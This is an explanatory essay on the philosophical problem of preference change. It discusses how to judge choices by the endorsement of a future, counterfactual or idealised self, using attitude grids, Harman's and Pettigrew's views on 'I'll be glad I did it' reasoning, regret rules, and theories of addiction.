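# Judging decisions by the preferences of a changed self, and the problem of preference change

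## What does it mean to judge a choice by a changed self?

In decision theory and the philosophy of well-being, the problem of preference change is how to evaluate a choice that alters what the chooser wants. Taking up a career, marrying, having a child or moving abroad can all do this. Many people apply an endorsement test to such choices, approving of one if their future self or a counterfactual self (the person they would be if things had gone differently) would endorse it.

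Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a philosopher who could either take a teaching post in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. Suppose she knows that she will come to prefer whichever life she chooses. Consulting her future preferences won't help her decide, because which preferences she will have depends on the choice she is trying to make.

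Bricker (1980) had already encountered this difficulty in *Prudence*, which sought to define the prudent act as the one that contributes most to a person's life by that person's own standards. But people's choices partly determine who they become, and so which standards they will have. Telling them to do whatever best satisfies the preferences of their whole life is therefore circular, because the act helps to create those preferences.

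### Preferences and expected utility

A preference here is an all-things-considered ranking of one option or outcome above another. The philosopher may love the Oxford libraries and still prefer Sweden after weighing everything. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how much the person values it.

Most choices have uncertain results, so the standard theory multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the option's expected utility, and a rational person picks an option with the highest expected utility. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, give the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. Suppose she values applying and getting in at 20, applying and being rejected at −10, and not applying at 0, and thinks she has a 40 per cent chance of getting in if she applies. The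 expected utility of applying is (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × −10) = 8 − 6 = 2, which is higher than the 0 for not applying, so she should apply.

The unit and zero point of such numbers are arbitrary. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares them to temperatures, which can describe the same weather in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The numbers do fix the order of the outcomes and the relative size of the gaps between them. That is enough for one person with one utility function, but it doesn't establish that the fiddler would value her life more than the lecturer would value hers. Several answers to the problem of preference change need such a comparison.

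In the university example, the applicant has her utilities before she decides, and her decision doesn't change them. Leonard Savage's 1954 version of the theory makes this a formal condition by requiring that the utility of an outcome not depend on the act that leads to it. The philosopher's case doesn't meet this condition, at least if the relevant utilities are the ones she will have afterwards, because the value she will then put on life in Sweden depends on whether she moved there. Assuming fixed utilities also constrains theorists, who could otherwise explain any puzzling behaviour by supposing a change of taste.

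If utilities merely summarize a person's preferences, Pettigrew grants that the theory needs no repair, because her present utilities already include how much she cares about what she will want later. But Pettigrew thinks utilities are real attitudes from which people form their preferences when they deliberate. Someone whose utilities change over time must then decide whether to calculate with the ones she has now, the ones she will have when the effects of her choice arrive, or some mixture.

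### Learning something new and wanting something new

The applicant could change her mind about applying in two ways. She might hear that competition is fierce this year and lower her estimate of her chances from 40 to 30 per cent. The expected utility of applying then drops to 6 − 7 = −1, and she prefers not to apply, although she values every outcome just as she did before. Or her estimate might stay at 40 per cent while she loses her taste for study, which she had valued for its own sake, so that getting in is worth only 10 to her. The expected utility is then 4 − 6 = −2, and she again prefers not to apply, this time because what she wants has changed.

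Strohmaier and Messerli call a change fundamental when it affects a preference that does not rest on any further preference. News can cause fundamental changes as well as ordinary ones. In their example, an outgoing person receives a letter reporting the death of someone close and afterwards no longer cares for company. The letter contained no information about what parties are like. It caused the loss of interest without giving a reason for it, so Strohmaier and Messerli do not count the case as a mere update of beliefs.

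Some economists deny that fundamental preferences change. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that a theory in which everyone shares the same stable tastes explains more than its rivals, and that apparent changes of taste are responses to new information or new costs. If they are right, the lecturer and the fiddler have the same fundamental preferences, and the conflict between them is only apparent.

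Psychological experiments provide some evidence on this question but don't settle it. After choosing between two things, people often value the chosen one more and the rejected one less than they did before. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on preference change in people who interact with AI systems, cites a meta-analytic review that found the effect robust across economic decisions. It also notes that the effect occurs mostly where people's initial preferences were weak or uncertain, and that learning and inference contribute to it. A person who had no firm view and infers one from her own choices may only be discovering what she likes. The experiments are therefore good evidence that choosing changes preferences, but weaker evidence that it changes fundamental ones. They also involve much smaller decisions than whether to emigrate.

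### Whose endorsement?

The endorsement test takes three forms, which differ in whose endorsement counts. In the most familiar form, the chooser considers whether the self that the choice would produce would endorse it. Someone on a sofa who thinks "if I go for a run, I'll be glad I did it" is reasoning this way, and so is the philosopher if she takes the job because she expects to be pleased with it once she has settled in.

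A person can also judge a choice by the preferences she would have if her circumstances had been different. A mid-career lecturer might wonder what she would think of her life if she had become a fiddler, or if she had grown up among musicians. Her current options need not lead to either of these selves, because they belong to lives she has already missed or never had the chance to live. They may also disagree completely with her own judgment.

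Or she can judge the choice by the preferences of an idealised self, a hypothetical version of herself who has full information and makes no errors of reasoning. This is meant to exclude verdicts that come from ignorance or muddle. But there may be more than one such self. Bykvist points out that what a well-informed person wants still depends on her psychological make-up, so a well-informed lecturer and a well-informed fiddler could still disagree.

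### The attitude grid

Bykvist sets out such disagreements in an attitude grid, a table with a row for each judging self and a column for each life being judged. A judging self is a version of the person whose preferences one might use to assess a life.

Take first the person whom the Oxford life would produce. In Bykvist's numbers she is neutral towards her own life, which gets 0, and has a negative attitude to the fiddler's life, which gets −2. Those two figures make up the Oxford row. The person whom the Swedish life would produce looks kindly on both lives. She gives Oxford 6 and Sweden 8. (Bykvist labels the lives only as two possible worlds; here Oxford is the first.)

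| Judging self | Life in Oxford | Life in Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford self | 0 | −2 |
| Sweden self | 6 | 8 |

U_A(B) is the value that the self produced by life A gives to life B, so U_Oxford(Sweden) is −2 and U_Sweden(Oxford) is 6. Each row shows how one self values every life, and each column shows how every self values one life. The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows how each self values the life she actually leads.

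Unlike on an ordinary utility scale, zero on this scale represents a neutral attitude. A positive number means favouring a life, which Bykvist explains roughly as being inclined to bring it about, being glad of it or seeing it in a good light, and a negative number means the reverse. The Oxford self prefers her life to the fiddler's, since 0 is more than −2, but she does not favour it. She therefore endorses Oxford if "endorse" means ranking a life above the alternative, but not if it means having a positive attitude to it.

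Each number is a rating of a whole life, including what the person would want while living it, and taking this into account removes some apparent conflicts. Bricker's example is a diner who orders a huge meal and wants dessert afterwards, but will no longer want it by the end of the meal. If the diner wants dessert only on condition that the appetite lasts, then even while ordering they prefer no dessert to an unwanted one, and the earlier and later selves agree. Some people want to be married on the same sort of condition, while others hold marriage sacred and prefer it even in lives where they would have stopped caring about it. Bykvist gives a plainer example of an unconditional preference, in which someone who now wants to be honest and healthy in the future wants this even for a future where they have become dishonest and lazy. The grid is meant for conflicts that rest on ideals of this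 kind, which are real conflicts.

To simplify, Bykvist also assumes that each self holds her attitudes with the same strength throughout her life, that all the lives last equally long, and that no cell is empty. These assumptions set aside conflicts within a single life. Bricker, for example, describes a man who attains every goal of his youth and looks back on them in old age with disgust. He would need at least two rows. The chooser's present self may also need her own row, if her current preferences match those of neither self she might become.

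### Choices that reinforce or frustrate themselves

In the career case each self prefers the life that produced her. Such a choice is self-reinforcing, because whichever option the chooser takes, she comes to prefer it. In symbols, U_A(A) is greater than U_A(B), and U_B(B) is greater than U_B(A). Pettigrew gives an example of how this can happen. A woman who values self-direction is considering joining the police, where she would have little of it. She knows that people tend to take on values that suit their jobs, so if she joins, she will probably come to care more about conformity and not find the work frustrating.

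In Bykvist's other main example, which had appeared a year earlier in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), someone is considering marriage, and each choice would instead make them prefer the other. If they marry, they will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that their own falls short, and prefer to be unmarried. If they stay unmarried, they will keep less exacting standards and prefer to be married. Bykvist's numbers are as follows, with the married life in the first row and column:

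| Judging self | Married life | Unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
| Married self | −2 | 0 |
| Unmarried self | 8 | 6 |

This choice is self-frustrating, meaning that whichever option the chooser takes, they will come to prefer the other. Here U_A(B) is greater than U_A(A), and U_B(A) is greater than U_B(B). Pettigrew describes a novelist in the same position. Writing her book would raise her literary standards above the level the book could meet, and she would wish she had not written it. If she left it unwritten, she would keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

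Pettigrew takes both terms from Hare and Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015). They address a slightly different subject, theories on which what a person ought to do can depend on what she believes she will do. In the cases that matter here, her values change with her choice, whether or not she has predicted what she will choose.

Some choices that change a person are neither self-reinforcing nor self-frustrating. In another of Bykvist's grids, the first self gives the two lives 10 and 5, and the second gives them 20 and 10. The second self rates both lives higher, but both selves prefer the first life. If endorsing a life means ranking it above its alternative, asking the future self gives a clear answer here, because she endorses the first life and not the second. In a self-reinforcing choice, she would endorse whichever option the person took. In a self-frustrating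 choice she would endorse neither, so a person who insists on her future self's approval would have to reject both marriage and staying single.

### Which cells should decide?

The career grid supports different conclusions depending on which numbers one compares. The Oxford row favours Oxford, and the Sweden row favours Sweden. If both selves' numbers belong to one scale, each column can be added up, and the two lives tie at 6. Comparing only how each self rates the life she leads favours Sweden, 8 to 0.

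The marriage grid is just as divided. Each self prefers the life she did not get, and the column totals again tie at 6. If we compare only the value each self gives her own life, −2 for the married self and 6 for the unmarried self, staying single looks much better, even though the person who stays single will wish she had married. Whether that wish should count against her choice depends on whether the decision should take into account U_Unmarried(Married), the 8 she gives to a life she will never lead.

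## When is "I'll be glad I did it" a good reason?

People usually apply the endorsement test informally, by asking themselves whether they will be glad of their choice. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should, which seems a good way to decide.

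A fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that motherhood would be easier later, and that a baby now would make it much harder to get a good education. But she also knows that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited, so she concludes that she should conceive now. Almost everyone thinks this is a mistake, yet her argument has the same form as the one about the paper.

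In Harman's sense, being glad that something happened means preferring it to what would have happened otherwise, so a mother can be glad she had her son on a day when she feels nothing but tired. Harman sets aside cases where the later gladness would be unreasonable, such as a drug that makes people ruin their lives and feel delighted about it. She also excludes gladness that comes from misleading evidence, as when an explorer wrongly believes that her expedition has made a great discovery. Neither exclusion applies to the young mother, who loves her son and understands exactly how she came to have him.

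### Reflection for Desires

Getting from "I'll be glad" to "I should" requires a principle that connects later preferences with present ones. Harman proposes Reflection for Desires, which says that a person should prefer something to be true now if she reasonably believes that she will one day reasonably prefer it, and that by then she will be no worse at knowing the facts or judging what is valuable. Strictly, this applies only to someone who has already settled on a choice, because until then she can't predict which preference she will have. She can then use the principle to check her decision before acting.

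The model is a principle about beliefs that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1984. If a person reasonably expects to have a certain degree of confidence in something later, and expects to be reasonable and no worse informed then, she should have that degree of confidence now. She should defer to her later self as she would to an expert. For example, someone who knows that tomorrow's forecast will reasonably leave her 80 per cent sure of rain on Saturday should be 80 per cent sure today.

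Harman allows that this may be right for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth doesn't change between today and tomorrow. Preferences would have a fixed target too if they always aimed at what is best. Anyone who saw that one outcome was better than another in every way she ought to care about would then have to prefer it. Harman thinks this is false, and her main case against it concerns a deaf baby.

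### Love and later preferences

The baby's parents can choose a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve and would enable him to understand speech. If they decline it, deafness will shape his friendships, interests and character. They will love the man he becomes and will not wish that he had turned out utterly different. Harman argues that they could reasonably feel this way even if they grant that his life would have gone better with the implant. The teenage mother can likewise admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, but she would then have had a different child, which she doesn't want.

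Neither preference would have been reasonable beforehand. The girl has no child to love yet, and the parents do not yet love their baby as the deaf adult he may become. Whom they love changes between the choice and the later preference, and this changes what they can reasonably prefer, even though nobody learns a relevant fact or becomes a better judge of value. So the girl can correctly predict that she will later have a reasonable preference that she ought not to have now, which means Reflection for Desires is false.

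In the deafness case, Harman assumes that being deaf is worse than being hearing, because deafness closes off important possibilities and the distinctive experiences of deaf culture don't make up for them. She acknowledges that this is controversial. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, rejects it, arguing that the possibilities a deaf person has need not be worse than the ones they lack, and philosophers such as Elizabeth Barnes hold that disability is a difference and not in itself a disadvantage. Harman doesn't need the premise that deafness is worse to reject Reflection for Desires, because the teenage mother's case is already a counterexample. But she does need it for her bolder claim that a person can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about. The teenage mother's case can't support that claim, because the outcome she prefers is at least good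 for her son, who would not otherwise exist, so Harman has to rely on the deafness case.

Her account of attachment has some independent support. Setiya (2016) argues in *Retrospection* that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give us reasons than to the fact that such reasons exist. For example, a mother knows her son's jokes and habits, but all she knows about the child she might have had later is that there would have been something to love.

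Harman extends the point beyond love with an example from Derek Parfit. A patient wakes up on Sunday unable to remember whether he had a very painful operation on Saturday or is about to have a less painful one. He hopes he had the Saturday operation, because then it is over. On Thursday he would rightly have preferred the Sunday operation, because it is less painful. If both preferences are reasonable, what it is reasonable for him to prefer can change even if whom he loves does not. The example is less persuasive than that of the teenage mother, however, because some philosophers think the patient's hope on Sunday is irrational.

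### What can defeat the reasoning

Harman thinks a person may still rely on what she will be glad of, unless she has reason to think the case is an exception. In a typical case, such as working on a paper, the value of the work explains both why she will be glad she did it and why she should do it. Her future gladness is therefore good evidence about what to do, though it isn't what makes the choice right.

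She gives a partial list of facts that would defeat the inference. The later gladness might be unreasonable, or it might come from misleading evidence, love for someone, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. A chooser who can see that one of these applies reasons badly if she still relies on the inference. If she has no way of knowing, she is unlucky but not at fault.

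The most important defeater for choices about careers and ways of life is the inability to identify with another possible self. Harman imagines joining the army reserves in peacetime. She likes her tendency to challenge authority and doesn't mind what others would call her laziness, but the army would make her tougher and more deferential, and she would come to value the change. On her account, predicting that she would be glad gives her no reason to enlist. Similarly, Bykvist's philosopher might be content as a fiddler after moving to Sweden, but if her contentment came from being unable to imagine herself as a lecturer, it would be poor evidence that she should move.

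These limits also affect what one can learn by asking other people. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman 2015) describes a woman who became a parent in her teens and says that she should not have done so, that she is glad she did, and that she would not recommend it to anyone. A less clear-sighted parent might conclude that her life is better for having had a child simply because she is glad to have hers. Harman suggests asking such a parent for her reasons. Her testimony reveals little about the value of parenthood if she mostly says that she would otherwise never have had this child, but it reveals much more if she can describe what she gained, what she lost and what her life might have been like without children.

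### When either choice would leave one glad

The girl's reasoning also faces a quicker objection. If she waits until her twenties, she will have another child, whom Harman calls Tommy, and will be glad she waited because otherwise Tommy would not exist. Since she will be glad whichever she chooses, she could argue from future gladness both that she should conceive now and that she should not, so at least one of the two arguments must be bad.

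Harman agrees, but thinks this is only part of what is wrong. The girl could avoid the contradiction by concluding only that either choice is reasonable, since she would be glad either way. People talk like this when they say "you can't go wrong". But she would still be mistaken, because her life will go so much better if she waits that conceiving now would be unreasonable, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that.

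A person might instead pick the option she would be more glad of. Harman argues that this fails too, using the example of Mary, who has four children and a career and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. Yet if Mary had the child, she would find it unbearable to think of the child not existing, whereas if she didn't, she would only be mildly satisfied that she had been prudent. She would be far more glad to have had the baby, but Harman still thinks she should not have it.

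### Comparing the wrong numbers

Pettigrew finds a different fault in the reasoning. In the notation of the attitude grid, a person will be glad she chose A if U_A(A) is greater than U_A(B), which is in the same row. Pettigrew thinks she should instead compare the numbers on the diagonal, U_A(A) and U_B(B), and also take into account what she prefers now.

Pettigrew illustrates this with a reader who must choose between two books she has read before, one bleak and one frothy. She is currently indifferent between them, but she knows she will get so caught up in whichever she picks that she will prefer having read it to having read the other. The bleak book will depress her, and afterwards she will place a low value on having read it and an even lower value on having read the frothy one. The frothy book will cheer her up, and she will place a high value on having read it. Pettigrew gives only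 the order of these values, so the numbers below are illustrative.

| Judging self | Bleak book | Frothy book |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 5 | 5 |
| Self after the bleak book | 2 | 1 |
| Self after the frothy book | 6 | 9 |

If she reads the bleak book, she will value that at 2 and reading the frothy one at 1, so she will be glad of her choice. If she reads the frothy book, she will value that at 9 and reading the bleak one at 6, so she will be glad then too. Pettigrew concludes that she must read the frothy book, even though she would be glad of either choice, because she would value that evening at 9 and an evening with the bleak book at only 2. Her present indifference does nothing to offset this difference. The 1 and the 6 don't affect his conclusion, because each is the value of something she would not have done.

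Present preferences matter in another of his examples, in which a reader chooses between a spy thriller and a romantic novel. This time, whichever book she reads, she will value it at, say, 9. If she now rates the romance 7 and the thriller 3, her present preference breaks the tie and she should read the romance, even though she would have been glad she had read the thriller.

Pettigrew treats a version of the young mother's choice in the same way. Deborah has a virus, and any child she conceives while carrying it will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. The danger will pass in three months. She will love whichever child she has and be glad of her choice, and he supposes that she will value either outcome equally once she is living with it. She now strongly prefers to wait, so on his view she should wait.

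Pettigrew reaches this verdict without claiming that love changes what it is reasonable to prefer, but he assumes that the later values are equal. If Deborah's love for the sick child raised the value she put on her life with it, the answer would depend on how much weight her present preference received. Mary's case raises the same difficulty. The strength of her gladness is the gap between two numbers in one row, whereas Pettigrew compares numbers from different rows, so her case doesn't refute him directly. But if love also raised the value she put on life with five children, his comparison could favour having a fifth. Harman can reject that choice however high the value is, and, unlike Pettigrew, she doesn't need to put the two later selves on a common scale.

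### Does it work even for a run?

Pettigrew goes further than Harman and rejects the reasoning even in everyday cases. The person on the sofa may be right that he will be glad if he goes for a run, but he might also be glad if he watched a film instead. He could add that he would regret the film, but Pettigrew thinks this is still not enough.

A last example, with another pair of books, shows why. One book is about two friends, and reading it would make the reader happy by reminding her of her closest friendship. She would then value that evening highly, but she would value an evening with the other book, about a large group of friends, even more. Reading about the large group would depress her, because her own friends have scattered. She would then give that book a low value and the book about two friends a lower one. So whichever she reads, she will prefer to have read about the large group.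 Pettigrew says that if she is indifferent beforehand, she should read about the two friends, because she would value that evening, if she had it, more than she would value the other evening if she had that one.

He admits that this can look paradoxical, and defends it with a choice between two menus. The first starts with a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The second starts with a pill that makes the diner hate sorbet, and hate the ice cream slightly less, and ends with the ice cream. Either way the diner will prefer ice cream to sorbet, but the first menu is better because it ends with a dessert the diner loves rather than one the diner hates. The example is convincing, but it concerns only taste, where the numbers measure enjoyment. It is less obvious that someone should choose a life because she would come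 to rate it highly by standards she now rejects.

Harman and Pettigrew disagree less about everyday choices than they seem to. Suppose that neither the run nor the film would change what the person values. He would then value the film equally whether he had run or watched it, so U_Run(Film) equals U_Film(Film). Comparing the run with either number gives the same answer, as does judging by his present values. Harman's later example of studying for an exam is similar, because the student cares more about the exam than about a film both the night before and the morning after. Here the student's prediction of being glad points to the right choice, though Pettigrew is right that it does so only with further premises, which the student has not stated. Neither philosopher would rely on that prediction alone for a choice that changes what the chooser values.

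### "You'll be glad I did it"

Parents use the same reasoning when they tell a child who hates piano lessons that she will be glad of them one day. Howard asks whether such a prediction can show that treating someone in a certain way is morally permissible. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought it could help, and described parental paternalism as a wager that children will come to see its wisdom.

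Howard tests the idea on a story that A. J. Liebling told in 1962. An old man from the Fratellini family of clowns recalled on French television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father could presumably predict his son's gratitude, but that did not make it permissible to break his legs.

John Rawls had dismissed such appeals altogether. He imagined a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to replace one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another, after which she endorses both the new belief and the treatment. Rawls held that her endorsement was irrelevant to whether the treatment had been justified. The psychiatrist seems to be arguing in a circle, because he justifies the treatment by an approval that the treatment itself produces. But Howard thinks Rawls moved too quickly, since all values have causes, and many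 of those causes lie in an upbringing that nobody chose. For Howard, what matters is whether the person later has reasons of her own for endorsing what others did to her.

So Howard keeps the appeal to later attitudes but requires the parent to consider both futures. A decision is justified if the child would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. The clown's decision to break his son's legs fails this test, since the son would also be glad to have kept them intact. Gladness about broken legs may also be an adaptive preference, a way of coping with the options he has lost. Gladness about healthy legs isn't suspect in this way, which gives his father a reason to leave him alone. The deaf child would reasonably be glad either way. That doesn't make both choices equally good, but his parents must decide on other grounds.

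On this approach the later attitude can still count when it comes from attachment, which Harman treats as a defeater. Howard objects that if attachment ruled it out, parents could not appeal to it for anything that shapes who a child becomes, including piano lessons. She also disagrees with Harman about the paper, arguing that Harman's gladness seemed decisive only because she expected to regret the film. If the alternative had been an evening with an old friend, Harman might have been glad of either choice, and her gladness about the paper would not have settled which to choose. But Howard doesn't follow Pettigrew in asking which future self would value its life more. She thinks a father can't justify his decision by how glad his son would be, because the decision helps to create the values behind that gladness.

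### Avoiding foreseeable regret

Applied to one's own life, Howard's rule is close to one that Harman had discussed, on which you should do something if you would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not doing it. The cases of the teenage mother and the deaf child are not counterexamples to this rule, because neither choice would lead to regret. Harman worries instead that if love can make it reasonable to prefer a worse outcome, some kind of aversion might make it reasonable to regret a better one. She considers torture, which is so horrible that someone might reasonably wish to have avoided it even if enduring it had been for the best. She finds no convincing case, but leaves the matter open. Someone who underwent torture to save her child, for instance, could hardly regret it reasonably. Pettigrew's reader would be a counterexample for anyone who accepts his verdict,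 because she would be glad to have read about the large group and would regret reading about the two friends.

Regret can also be a poor guide because it depends on what people dwell on. Schroeder (2018), in *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, describes a doctor who applies for fellowships and ranks a famous hospital first, although it is really her third choice. She expects that if a fellowship elsewhere went badly, constant reminders of the famous hospital would make her regret it more. Schroeder finds her decision understandable for someone who wants to be at peace with the story of her own life. But her expected regret is weak evidence about which fellowship would suit her best.

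Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, gives the rule against regret a precise form. He starts from a maxim named after the singer Edith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. In a self-frustrating choice such as Bykvist's marriage case nobody could obey it. His formal version, Desire Reflection, requires that a thing be as desirable to a person now as she expects it to be later, on average:

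Des_now(X) = E_now(Des_later(X))

Here Des stands for desirability and E for a probability-weighted average. A person can satisfy this and still know that her tastes will change, as when she likes bananas today and knows that she will like oranges better tomorrow. But she violates it if she wants a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will want an orange for that lunch.

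Such reversals can cost money. Suppose a stall delivers orange juice to someone every morning. Today she would pay 10 cents to get coffee instead the day after tomorrow, but she knows that tomorrow she will pay 10 cents to change the order back. If she makes both payments, she loses 20 cents and still gets orange juice. Arntzenius concedes that she could foresee this and refuse to make the first payment, but he still finds something worrying about the reversal.

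Desire Reflection allows some foreseeable regrets. Schroeder discusses a case from Donald Regan in which ten miners are trapped in one of two flooding shafts and a rescuer doesn't know which. Blocking the right shaft would save all ten, blocking the wrong one would save none, and blocking neither would save nine. The rescuer should block neither, even though she will later learn which shaft they were in and think she should have blocked it. If the shafts are equally likely, she now values blocking the first at five lives, the average number it would save. Later she will value it at either ten or zero, which still average five, so she can foresee the regret without violating Desire Reflection.

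Love, however, does produce violations of Desire Reflection. The girl who has decided to conceive can expect to value that choice far more in later life than she should now. Harman says that her examples leave the plain rule against regret untouched, but they do count against the full form of Desire Reflection. Arntzenius relies only on a weaker version, which forbids reversals that come merely from learning new evidence. He compares the later self to a friend who shares your beliefs and values but has learned something he may not reveal, and can only advise you what to do. You should obviously take his advice, because he wants the same things as you and differs only in what he knows. The contented fiddler whom Bykvist's philosopher might become would know more about life in Sweden, but she would also want different things, so the philosopher can't treat her approval as advice from such a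 friend.

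## Why can the test approve of addiction or overwork?

The contented fiddler may well have a good life. But a choice can also lead someone into a bad life and make them prefer it. The following grid uses invented numbers to describe a person who could stay sober or become addicted to a drug.

| Judging self | Sober life | Addicted life |
|---|---|---|
| Sober self | 10 | −20 |
| Addicted self | 2 | 12 |

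The sober self prefers sobriety by 30 points and the addicted self prefers addiction by 10, so the choice is self-reinforcing. Each self also has a positive attitude to the life she leads. So if this person becomes addicted, she will endorse her addiction in either sense of "endorse", although her sober self rates that life at −20. Harman would disregard her approval if the drug had warped her perceptions, but this addict sees exactly what she loses through her habit and no longer minds.

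Sobriety scores higher when we add up the columns, by 12 to −8, but addiction scores higher, by 12 to 10, when we compare only how each self rates her own life. The comparison that Pettigrew recommends between future selves therefore gives the wrong answer here unless the person's present values also count.

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) suggests comparing how strongly a person would prefer each option after choosing it. In his example, he could go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*, and he would regret neither. If he would be very glad to have read the play but only mildly glad to have gone to the party, reading the play gives him the better evening.

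In the grid this favours sobriety, because a preference of 30 points is stronger than one of 10. But the drug could reverse the result just by making the addicted self despise sobriety. If she rated the sober life at −40 instead of 2, she would prefer addiction by 52 points, even though she would value her own life no more than before.

### When is later approval evidence?

Approval is evidence that a choice is good only if approval is more likely to follow a good choice than a bad one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a career would be good for her. She also thinks she would be 90 per cent likely to approve of it if it were good, and 20 per cent likely if it were bad. Learning that she would approve should then raise her confidence that the career would be good to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 66 per cent.

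Now suppose almost everyone who enters the career comes to approve of it, so that she would have a 95 per cent chance of approving whether it was good for her or not. The same calculation gives (0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.95), or 30 per cent, which is the probability she started with. Her approval is no evidence that the career was good for her, because she would be just as likely to approve if it were not.

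This argument assumes that a life can be good or bad for someone whatever she thinks of it. Some philosophers deny this and think a good life consists in getting what one wants. They count the addict's satisfied desires as part of what makes her life good, so they need a different objection to the test.

### Parfit's drug in unlimited supply

Parfit imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes painful only if it goes unsatisfied for an hour, and he will give you all the drug you need. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and you will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

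Parfit uses the case against summative theories of well-being, which add up all a person's satisfied desires, weighted by their strength, and subtract the unsatisfied ones. You would rather not be an addict, and you will always regret having become one. But if, for example, your unsatisfied desire not to be an addict has a strength of 2 each day and your satisfied craving has a strength of 10, every day of addiction adds 8 to the total. A summative theory therefore implies that Parfit has benefited you by making you an addict, which he finds implausible.

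Parfit proposes to count only global desires, meaning desires about one's whole life or about a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer a life without the addiction both before and after the first injection, so your global desires oppose it. The morning cravings don't count separately, because you have already taken them into account. Parfit rejects the alternative of excluding any desire that a person would prefer not to have. Someone in agony has an intense desire for the pain to stop, and would also prefer not to have that desire. If it didn't count, being in agony couldn't be bad for them.

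In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood disputes both the case and the remedy. He doubts that anyone could strongly want an injection, know that they were getting it, and go on wanting it throughout, yet feel no pleasure. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, he sees little difference between this drug and a daily coffee that someone craves and can always get. He also points out that a person can consider a single morning's injection as a whole, so it is unclear why the desire for it isn't global.

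Heathwood's comparison with coffee is persuasive for a drug as harmless as Parfit's, but most addictions do serious damage. Even if Heathwood's objections fail, counting only global desires doesn't change the verdict of the addict in the grid, who doesn't regret her addiction. Her 2 and 12 already reflect a preference about whole lives, so she still approves. The remedy works in Parfit's example because he stipulates that you will always regret your addiction, which means his addict fails the endorsement test even without the remedy.

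Heathwood gives his own example of a choice that leads you to approve of it. A billionaire offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want and a career that bores you. A "complacency pill", an idea Heathwood takes from Bricker, will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. You would get far more of what you wanted than if you refused. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, but says that he would refuse the offer and that refusing doesn't seem irrational. On this view, what would be best for a person can differ from what she has most reason to choose. This position is consistent, but it implies that a contented addict is better off than she would have been sober, provided she gets enough of what she now wants.

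### The willing addict

A stricter test would require the person to approve of her own preferences. Many addicts would fail it, because they have a second-order preference not to want the drug. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, describes three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it without success. The "wanton" addict never considers which of his desires he wants to act on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his craving began to fade, he would take steps to restore it.

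The willing addict passes the stricter test because he wants the drug and wants to be someone who wants it. Frankfurt uses him to make a point about responsibility, arguing that the addict takes the drug freely even though his craving would have moved him to take it whether he liked it or not. That doesn't imply that the addiction is good for him.

Second-order approval can't serve as an independent check, because a drug that changes what people want may also change what they want to want. Frankfurt doesn't restrict the grounds for such approval and allows that a person may form it capriciously. A third level wouldn't help either, since someone wholly committed to his craving could approve of his approval too. Ruling out the willing addict would require another condition, such as one on how he came by his preferences.

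### Rational addiction

A well-known economic model treats addiction as something a person could sensibly plan. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, suppose that her utility at any moment depends on how much of the addictive good she uses (c), how much she consumes of everything else, and a stock of past use (S). In the basic version, the stock grows with each use and fades at a rate δ:

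rate of change of S = c − δS

If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers her utility and earnings, but it can also raise the value of one more dose. A heavy smoker, for example, may get less out of life than a non-smoker but more relief from the next cigarette. She foresees all this and chooses the plan with the highest total lifetime utility, discounting the future at a rate σ. The full price of a dose to her is what she pays for it plus the later harm it will do.

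For Becker and Murphy, a person is potentially addicted to something if using more of it now leads her to use more later. This happens when a larger stock raises the value of another dose by more than it raises the full price. In symbols, the condition is

(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

α_cS measures how much past use adds to the value of another dose, and −α_SS measures how quickly additions to the stock become more harmful. A high σ makes the condition easier to meet, so impatient people are more prone to addiction.

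Strong addictions also have a tipping point. If a person's stock is below it, her use eventually falls to zero, and if her stock is above it, her use climbs to a high level. A stressful period can therefore leave someone with a lasting addiction. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who began using drugs in Vietnam. Most stopped after returning home, but many did not.

In this model the person's fundamental preferences never change, because one utility function covers her whole life and only her stock of past use varies. If she foresaw the addicted life in the grid and rated it at −20, she would never start. If she does start, she is following a plan she thought best beforehand. That earlier approval would carry more weight than the approval in the grid, because it didn't come from the drug.

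Critics objected that the model implies that addicts are happy, when real ones are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often turn to addictive goods because of a divorce, a death or another misfortune, and would be even unhappier if someone stopped them. That may be true, but it compares using the drug with being deprived of it, and doesn't show that the addict is better off than if she had never started.

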